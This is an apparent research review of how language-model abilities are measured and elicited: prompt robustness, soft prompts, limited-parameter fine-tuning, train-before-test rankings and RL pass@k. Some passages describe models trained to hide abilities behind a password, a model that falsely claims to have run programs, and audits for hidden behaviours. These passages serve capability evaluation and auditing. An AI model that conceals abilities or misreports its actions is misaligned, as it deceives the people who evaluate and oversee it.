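*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting consistency separately for each kind of prompt change. Consistency is the share of a question's prompt variants that produce the model's most common answer. If 8 out of 10 variants lead to "B", consistency is 0.8. Across four model families, it averaged 0.913 when the researchers paraphrased the instructions, 0.808 when they changed the layout and 0.407 when they reordered the answer options. Answers were less stable for questions about opinions and values than for questions with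 a correct answer, so a chatbot's reply to one survey question may be poor evidence of its politics.

The consistency score for option order is surprisingly low. It was 0.485 even on factual questions, most of which models of this kind usually answer correctly. This may be because the comparison used the options' letters rather than their content. If "Paris" moves from option A to option C, a model that always chooses Paris will give two different letters. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels, such as numbers, back to the original letters, but they don't describe a similar step for reordered options. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 1, so high consistency isn't a sign of ability.

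A test that requires answers to be both consistent and correct avoids this last problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

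Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four chances within a family of questions, these five got at least one right in every family. When they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

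The best models' scores could fall this much even if rewording gave them no particular trouble. A model that is right 97% of the time and fails at random will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time. The stricter score shows how quickly small error rates add up, which matters to anyone who wants to run such a model thousands of times without checking its work.

The exam cannot show how often current models fail at simple tasks in general, because it included an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and a model's failure on it looked absurd. The failures were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Averaging over more prompts would not fix this kind of weakness.

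## Training a model to find out what it can do

Training a model on a task removes much of the guesswork about prompts. The 2021 post called testing models this way "ecological evaluation". Nost's argument for it drew on the GPT-3 paper's comparison of GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller.

### GPT-3 and BERT-Large

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on the training data of SuperGLUE, which covers eight language-understanding tasks and has about 125,000 examples in all. GPT-3 had 32 solved examples of each task to draw on and no training on them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

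| Task | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Few-shot GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| CB (does a text support a claim?) | 83.6 | 75.6 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 69.6 | 49.4 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.6 | 80.1 |
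| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 24.1 | 30.5 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news summary) | 71.3 | 90.2 |
| SuperGLUE average, with further measures for three tasks | 69.0 | 71.8 |

Results like these led nost to claim that either few-shot prompting hid much of GPT-3's ability or its extra size had added very little. The scores on individual tasks are evidence against the second possibility. GPT-3 was about 20 points ahead on COPA and ReCoRD without being trained on either task, and its average was low partly because it did no better than guessing on WiC. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC, and none worked. They suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences, but its failure with a handful of prompts could not show whether it lacked the ability.

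### What training did for GPT-2

GPT-style models read text from left to right, while BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap. Researchers had found that GPT-style models did badly on language-understanding tasks even after fine-tuning, and many assumed that the design was unsuitable. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, challenged this with a method called P-tuning. It replaces the words of a prompt with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and adjusts those numbers by training. They compared it with two other ways of training the same models on seven of the SuperGLUE tasks:

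| Training method | BERT-Large | GPT2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, without a prompt | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a hand-written prompt | 73.1 | 74.9 |
| P-tuning | 74.6 | 75.6 |

GPT2-medium is about the same size as BERT-Large. When nost learned of these results in November 2021, nost corrected the post, where nost had wrongly written that no one knew how GPT-style models would do on such a test. Nost still knew of no similar result for a model as large as GPT-3.

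Nearly all of GPT2-medium's improvement came from adding an ordinary written prompt to the fine-tuning, and the trained vectors added less than a point more. The table shows that a training-based test can badly understate a model's ability, since the same model with the same training data scored 63.1 or 74.9 depending on how the researchers set up the task. Because Liu and colleagues trained the model's weights along with the vectors in these tests, the table does not show what a better prompt alone can get GPT-2 to do.

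On WiC, GPT2-medium reached 69.4% after P-tuning, 20 points above GPT-3's few-shot score. A model of this design can therefore do the task at a five-hundredth of GPT-3's size, though the training may have taught it how. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues allowed only 32 training examples per task, plus 32 for choosing settings. A P-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT and far smaller than GPT-3, still beat GPT-3's few-shot scores on six of the seven tasks, so BERT-style models don't need thousands of examples to compete. But it got only 56.3% on WiC. If 32 examples are too few to bring out the ability and thousands are enough, some of the ability may have come from the examples.

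The researchers did keep the weights fixed in a test of factual knowledge, in which models completed statements such as "Dante was born in". GPT2-xl, with 1.5 billion weights, got 22.8% right with hand-written prompts and 54.4% with trained vectors. A model with 11 billion weights went from 23.1% to 64.2%. The trained vectors could not have held thousands of separate facts about people and places, though they could have learned which answers are common. If many of the people in the data were born in London, a prompt that makes "London" more likely will raise the score without drawing on any knowledge of who was born where.

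### From a small classifier to full fine-tuning

A tester can choose how much of the model to change. The smallest intervention leaves the model unchanged and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, on its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The probe learns to predict something from them, such as whether a review is positive. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds on new reviews, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. The model may still not use that information when it writes an answer.

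A soft prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but the model produces the answer itself. It only adds a few vectors in front of the input text.

The next step is to change a small part of the model. Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and then adds a constant, called a bias. Bias-only tuning adjusts only these constants. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a correction to the model's large weight matrices, made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, two thin matrices of width 16 contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

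Any of these can also be part of a reinforcement-learning agent like the one nost described.

Each step gives the optimizer more freedom, so failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability, but if the model succeeds, it is harder to tell whether it had the ability before training. Soft prompts are an appealing compromise because they can be powerful without changing the model's weights.

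### How to optimize a soft prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, developed the simplest version of the method on T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights. A model begins by converting each token of its input into a vector. In the largest T5, each vector has 4,096 numbers. An ordinary prompt can use only the vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary, but a soft prompt can use any numbers at all. Training it works like this:

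1. Put a fixed number of extra vectors, say 100, in front of the vectors for the question. They can start as random numbers or as copies of the vectors for the possible answers.
2. Run the model and note the probability it gives to the correct answer.
3. Compute the loss, −log P(correct answer | soft prompt, question), which is small when that probability is high.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how a slight change in each number of the soft prompt would alter the loss.
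5. Move those numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
6. Repeat with new examples, then test the finished prompt on questions it has not met.

Lester and colleagues repeated the cycle 30,000 times, using 32 examples each time. Most of the resulting vectors had no readable meaning, although those that started as answer words tended to stay close to those words.

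At the largest size, the soft prompt did as well on SuperGLUE as fine-tuning all 11 billion weights. With a soft prompt, even T5-Large beat few-shot GPT-3, which is more than 220 times its size. The smaller models did worse with soft prompts than with full fine-tuning. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods that train few weights, reports that the two become comparable at about 10 billion weights. Soft prompts therefore probably understate what small models could do with more thorough training. Comparing models of different sizes by soft prompts alone could exaggerate the benefits of size, as ordinary prompts can.

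The method can also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. In pre-training, the original T5 models learned to fill in missing passages between special markers, and every output began with a marker. When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on these models, only two of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks the middle sizes never learned to output a valid label and scored zero, while the smallest model did better. Training the models further to continue ordinary text, for a tenth as many steps as the original pre-training, improved the results at every size. Without this further training, a tester would have concluded that the smallest model understood English better than models many times larger.

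### Measuring how far away a behaviour is

Lester and colleagues noticed that larger models needed shorter soft prompts. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using the required length as a measurement. The "conditional distance" between a model and a behaviour is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold:

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

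Here L(n) is the loss after training a soft prompt of n vectors, and T is the threshold. If one vector is enough to reach the threshold, the behaviour is easily accessible, but if no number is enough, the model may not be able to produce it from any input. When there is no obvious threshold, the tester can look for saturation, the point at which adding another vector no longer lowers the loss meaningfully.

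Nordby tried this on Pythia, a family of small open models, using sizes from 70 million to 410 million weights. These are the losses for the 70-million model on two tasks, with a dash where Nordby does not report that length:

| Vectors in the soft prompt | Repeating one token | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.31 |
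| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 256 | – | 1.01 |
| 512 | – | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | – | 0.995 |

Four vectors were enough to get almost perfect repetition. Chess prediction kept improving until about 512 vectors, and even then the models struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the models probably had no significant hidden ability at chess. The long prompts may have combined parts of other abilities to imitate the look of a move list. If so, a falling loss is not enough to show that a model is getting closer to an ability, and the tester also has to check the model's output.

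Nordby also trained soft prompts for ordinary text prediction, the task the models had trained on throughout pre-training. The prompts did not improve prediction on the kind of text used in pre-training. This was a useful check, because a large improvement there would probably have meant that the method was measuring something other than hidden ability.

Soft prompts might work even on a model that was concealing an ability. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide the workings that gradient descent shaped, because a soft prompt is trained the same way. This claim seems too strong. Gradient descent can in principle reach anything that affects the output, but it can get stuck, as it did with the middle-sized T5 models. In Nordby's path-finding task, prompts of 16 vectors did better than prompts of 64 on the two larger models, probably because limited computing power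 cut the training short. The measured distance therefore depends on the optimizer and its settings as well as on the model.

### Does training reveal an ability or teach it?

The main objection to all these tests is that training may create the ability it is supposed to reveal, so a strict tester would keep the weights fixed. Nost doubted that this mattered, because tuning only the biases can bring the benefits of full fine-tuning, and changing these constants mostly makes the model respond more or less strongly to patterns it can already recognize.

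A 2025 study gives this reply more support. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes fine-tuning in which the researchers let only a few randomly chosen parameters (adjustable numbers) change. They measured how much of the gap between the untuned and the fully fine-tuned model each number of parameters recovered:

recovered share = (score with a few parameters − score before) / (score with full fine-tuning − score before)

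Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, training a hundred parameters might bring it to as much as 60%, and training ten thousand to 78%. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters can store 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is far too little to contain a skill such as answering science questions, so most of the skill must already have been in the weights that training left unchanged.

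But 200 bytes is plenty to store "answer with a single letter". If an untuned model loses most of its points by answering in the wrong form, a hundred parameters could recover half the gap just by correcting the form. The training would still have revealed an ability, though a less surprising one than the figure suggests. A soft prompt can be much larger. A hundred vectors for the largest T5 contain 409,600 numbers, so training them may teach the model something new even though its weights stay fixed.

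The type of training doesn't show whether the model already had an ability, either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced without them. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model could already do, especially when the training penalizes it for moving far from its starting point.

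The distinction between bringing out an ability and teaching one matters most when someone wants to know how easily a model could become dangerous. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. This is a reason to measure how much training is needed, as Harding and Sharadin suggested.

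### Counting the bits

The simplest control is to train on very little data. As with the French translations, a handful of examples can show a model which task the tester wants but can't teach it the language, so success after so little training is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. A failure may only mean that the training was too short.

Donoway and colleagues replace the rough idea of "little data" with a quantity measured in bits. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss on that example's answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability P, the loss in bits is −log₂ P. A coin-flip guess on a yes-or-no question costs 1 bit, and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. After the last of n examples, the tester measures the average loss on new questions. The excess description length, or EDL, is:

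EDL = (sum of the losses recorded during training) − n × (average loss on new questions afterwards)

Two invented models show why this is useful. Both start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, which gives a loss of 1 bit per question, and both have a loss of 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model guesses on 10 examples, and then its loss drops straight to 0.1. Its losses add up to 10 + 99 = 109 bits, and subtracting the final loss over all 1,000 examples (1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits) leaves 9. The second model improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its losses average 0.55 and add up to 550 bits, which leaves 450. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second had to absorb 50 times as much information. Probably the second model was learning the task, while the first only needed to find out which task it was.

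A tester can check the measure with random labels. If a coin flip decides every answer, the model may memorize the training examples, but this won't help it with new ones. The recorded losses then average about 1 bit, the final loss is also 1 bit, and the EDL is about zero. A clearly positive EDL means the training data contained something that carried over to new questions.

The model may have learned the answer format rather than the intended skill. Models usually learn the format early and quickly, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. The EDL also depends on the training procedure. For example, a higher learning rate can change it even if the model and data are the same, so comparisons should keep the procedure fixed.

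The paper supports the idea mainly with mathematics and simplified examples. *Bits That Count*, published later in 2026, reports measurements on several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Many real cases presumably fall between these extremes, because a model can know part of what a task requires.

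### Comparing with a model that lacks the ability

A probe raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a powerful enough classifier can learn the task itself from almost any input. Random labels can test for this if the probe could memorize them. Suppose a probe has to tell nouns from verbs. The tester gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "table" is always a 1 and "river" always a 0, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If it scores 95% on nouns and verbs and 93% on the arbitrary labels, it can memorize word lists, and the 95% is weak evidence about the model. If it scores only 60% on the arbitrary labels, memorizing is a much less likely explanation for the 95%.

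Another baseline is a network with random weights. If a probe or soft prompt works about as well on that network as on the pre-trained model, the score came from training the probe or prompt. But the random network knows no language at all, so a pre-trained model could easily beat it without having the ability being tested. Beating it shows only that pre-training helped in some way.

A stricter baseline is a model with the same pre-training except for the skill under test. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built one using a collection of simple children's stories. They trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Finally, they fine-tuned them to write twists again. The control model had learned from stories without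 twists. This is the share of stories with a twist, as judged by a classifier, for the control and for two of the models that started from the same level:

| Steps of training to write twists | Two models that once wrote twists | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

After 30 or 300 steps, the models that had written twists before were clearly ahead of the control, though prompting alone would not have separated them. After 3,000 steps the difference had disappeared, because the control had learned to write twists too. A tester who looked only at that final score would have learned nothing about what each model knew before the training.

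Pre-training a second large model with one skill missing, for comparison, is too expensive. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead compare the model they are testing with existing models of similar size that are not known to show the behaviour being studied. They also train the same model on unrelated behaviours. They study tendencies more than abilities, since all the models could produce the behaviours with enough training.

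One of Kane and colleagues' cases is Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes pretends to have run a program. Their ordinary test prompts never triggered this behaviour. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did, but none that made the model rage at the user or recommend hard drugs. They fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, letting only a random 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters change. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for pretending to run programs, and 0% for the other two behaviours. The model learned all three when the whole adapter was trained and none when too few parameters were.

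When a behaviour is compared with control behaviours, it will look as though the model already had it if it is easier to learn than the controls. Comparing with other models accounts for this, but those models may differ in many other ways. Kane and colleagues also built five models with known hidden behaviours and tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour by finding which behaviour it learned fastest. This worked for four of the models. The fifth model's behaviour, leaving a list of jobs half finished, was hard for every model to learn under the limit, including the one that already had it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

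### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Jain and colleagues also looked inside small models to see what fine-tuning had done. In one experiment, they trained a model to count a given letter in a string, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

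That seems to be roughly what the model learned. After fine-tuning, it did well only on strings with the same regularity. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activations, and removing as few as 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a. Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin addition to an existing ability a "wrapper". When the model had been trained more on counting b during pre-training, it used that ability instead and did well on strings without the regularity.

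This supports nost's view that light fine-tuning mostly puts existing abilities to use. It also shows how a test can mislead, because the model would have passed a test on similar strings without being able to count b. The result applies mainly to gentle training, since fine-tuning did change how the model counted when the learning rate was higher and the misleading regularity was absent.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 models fine-tuned for different purposes. The parts of the network most associated with an ability, such as mathematics in a particular language, overlapped far more between versions than chance would predict. This fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves much of the existing structure in place, but it does not show that the model works the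 same way as before.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) studied suppressed abilities by training models to hide them unless the prompt contained a password. Their online summary reports that fine-tuning was the best way to bring the abilities back without the password.

### How much effort helps, and who can make it

How much elicitation effort adds to a score depends on how badly the model does with the tester's starting prompt. Trained vectors more than doubled the scores of GPT-2 models in the factual test by Liu and colleagues, but added nothing to Pythia's ordinary text prediction. The 2025 study of randomly chosen parameters found a more regular pattern. As the number of these parameters grew, the share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve across model families and sizes, including in reasoning models. The curve held when the models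 had more computing power to spend on each answer, so longer reasoning does not seem to make this kind of training redundant.

If the pattern holds for other tasks, training a fairly small number of parameters would show most of what full fine-tuning can. A tester could train ten thousand parameters, then twenty thousand, and stop when the score levels off. But the curve only shows progress towards the result of full fine-tuning, which can itself fall short. For example, GPT2-medium scored 63.1 on SuperGLUE with every weight trained.

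*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common ways for a developer to bring out dangerous abilities: prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse requests, and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. Outside testers often can't do either with the strongest models, because the companies keep the weights private and sell access through a text-only interface. Such an interface also rules out training a soft prompt, which requires feeding in vectors that correspond to no text and running calculations backwards through the weights. Nordby sees this as an advantage because soft prompts give ordinary users no new means of attack, and expects the method to be most useful to the laboratories and the outside testers they have approved.

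Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload examples and can then use the trained model without seeing its weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that such services could be adapted to train only a chosen share of the parameters, so that outsiders could run audits like theirs. The company would still decide which models to offer and what training data to accept. It also has reason to be cautious, since Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task can accidentally remove a model's safety training.

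Nost complained in 2021 that people who fine-tuned models mostly worked with small ones, while those interested in the largest models mostly prompted them. Limited access helps maintain this division. The largest model Kane and colleagues trained has 35 billion parameters, and Nordby's largest Pythia had 410 million. When an outside tester reports that one of the strongest commercial models cannot do something, the evidence is usually that the model failed when prompted, and only the developer can check whether a little training would change the result.

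## Giving every model the same practice before the test

A little training can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose model A scores 70% on an exam and model B scores 62%. If A's developer put thousands of exam questions into its training data and B's developer used none, some of the eight-point gap comes from that practice. A tester can allow for this by training both models on the same practice questions and testing them again. This applies the 2021 idea of ecological evaluation to comparing models, since the training rewards both models for the ability under test.

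### Seeing the test and practising for it

Contamination means that test items have got into a model's training data. Developers look for it by comparing the two sets of text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that string matching misses paraphrased test items. Datasets derived from a benchmark can also leak its content without repeating its words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items. This check looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that overlap in meaning.

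Even a perfect check of this kind would miss task familiarity, which is practice with the kind of question a benchmark asks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists several ways base models get this practice. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in pre-training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of training text partly by how well models trained on different mixtures did on benchmarks.

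Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Practising four-option questions makes a model better at answering new ones, whereas memorizing the answers to a test may not help it with new questions. However, the improvement from practice may not carry over to questions in another form.

### The lead that disappeared

To measure the effect of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these practices at around that time. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

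score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is the computing power used in pre-training, r is the score from guessing, and c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both benchmarks. The older models had gained much more from the practice than the newer ones, and some had risen from chance level to well above it.

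Even after fine-tuning on that scale, models pre-trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not erased all the real differences between models. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of some older models and compared them with the originals. The gap between them was much like the one between newer and older models, and training both groups on the practice material removed it.

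Changing the form of the questions gave more direct evidence. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use the cloze form, which hides the lettered options. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this form, but they led by roughly as much as on MMLU when the same questions included lettered options. Putting MMLU into cloze form made their lead on it disappear. Newer models had apparently become better at choosing a letter, without knowing much more about the subjects than older models with the same computing power.

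Equal practice also changed the rankings. The average model moved 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved 21. Models released since November 2023 had appeared to score higher than older models trained with the same computing power, but equal practice shrank that advantage to about a sixth of its apparent size. Newer models could still be better, since many had been trained with more computing power. Llama 3 8B also nearly matched Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of training computation, while needing far less computing power to run.

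Practice also made improvement with model size look less sudden. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat it at about the scale of Pythia 410M, which is about a seventeenth the size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had attributed many such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, but the jump on MMLU remained under a smoother measure based on probabilities. The effect of practice is good evidence for nost's claim that prompting hides more of what small models can do than of what large ones can do, and so exaggerates the effect of size.

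### Getting benchmarks to agree

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared the ranking from each benchmark with the ranking from every other, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

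τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for two unrelated ones. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% of the time after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

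A model's score before practice can be very misleading. On an open version of Natural Questions, Qwen1.5-14B first ranked 50th out of 61 models, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After both had practised, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 14th and the GPT-2 model ranked 57th.

Fine-tuning could have created the agreement by making all the models alike in some way. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, this measurement before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78), so the order was largely present beforehand. The result also suggests that models that predict text better usually do become better at answering questions once trained to do so. The measurement agreed much less well with the rankings for instruction-tuned models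 (τ of 0.51), because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting general text.

Rankings can agree without being much use to a customer. After the practice, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it rose with the computing power used in pre-training. A table that mostly sorts models by computing power will be very consistent, but it won't help someone find a model unusually good at medicine. The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out six candidate benchmarks that showed anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

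The public leaderboard LM-Harmony ranks models in this way. Its introduction compares ordinary leaderboards to an exam that favours a weaker student who crammed over a stronger one who didn't. Equal practice might also discourage cramming. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that under current rules it has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. When the organizer trains every model before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This makes sense because a developer gains little by adding practice that every competitor will get anyway.

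### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and substitutes can be poor. MMLU's official training material consists largely of reading comprehension, while the test is mostly about knowledge. The choice of material can also change scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each on 1,000 worked solutions from one of four datasets. Their scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, differed by more than 16 percentage points. So even if every model gets the same practice, a tester could favour one by choosing material that suits it.

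Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself:

1. Take one question with its correct answer. The model makes 32 attempts, a program rewards the correct ones, and the update makes attempts like those more likely. Repeat this on the same question.
2. Take the benchmark's questions without their answers. The model makes 32 attempts at each, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the attempts that reached it.
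3. Test the trained model on the benchmark's questions, now marking it against the real answers.

Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts at a problem end in "12", ten end in "15", and the rest are scattered. The program rewards "12". The model's success rate on the problem should then rise from 44% towards 100% if the correct answer is 12, but fall from 31% towards zero if it is 15. The second step therefore mostly makes a model give its most common answer almost every time.

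The choice of the single labelled question changed the MATH500 score by less than one percentage point. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91.

Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the base model. After every model had gone through the procedure, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of them. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may be gains in familiarity with the task.

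The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the scores before the practice came from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves. A similar test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model shows why this matters. The base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, but its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, perhaps because the set-ups differed or the extra training did some harm. Still, the gap closed mostly because the base model improved. It trained on one labelled question and its own answers to the others, which is very little to learn mathematics from.

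The exception was distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions written by a stronger one. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead after the practice. Wang and Heckel limited every answer to 3,072 tokens, which is more likely to have hurt these models than helped them, because they tend to write long solutions.

Training a model on the test questions, even without the answers, might improve its score only on those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 into two halves of 250 problems, trained models on one half and tested them on both. Scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated. The models had evidently learned something that applied to new problems of the same kind. The check used one benchmark and models with at most about 3 billion weights, so a tester should repeat it with larger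 models and other benchmarks.

### A clinical benchmark

Unfamiliarity probably matters more on specialized tests, which look less like anything in a model's training. Wang and Heckel used MIMIC-CDM, a set of patient cases in which the model diagnoses one of four conditions from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. For the first step, they used four labelled cases, one of each condition.

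After practice, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up about as accurate as the doctors in an earlier study. Testing these models without practice would have badly underestimated what they could do.

The labelled cases were essential for at least one model. Without them, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. The procedure kept rewarding that answer once it became the model's most common one. The model scored 25% because the researchers averaged accuracy over the four conditions.

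The comparison with doctors doesn't show that these models could diagnose patients, because the prompt contained all the evidence and a set of diagnostic criteria, and there were only four possible conditions. Wang and Heckel didn't use the benchmark's more realistic version, in which the model must decide which examinations and tests to request.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If a base model can nearly catch up after so little practice, perhaps the longer reinforcement learning behind reasoning models also adds little that is new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made a well-known case for this view. They relied on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

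pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented test with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

After training, the model solves problem A far more reliably but no longer solves problem B, which it used to solve on rare occasions. It therefore looks three times as good as it did before training when given one attempt per problem, but half as good when given 256.

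Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation was again the exception, since the distilled model scored higher than its base model at every k.

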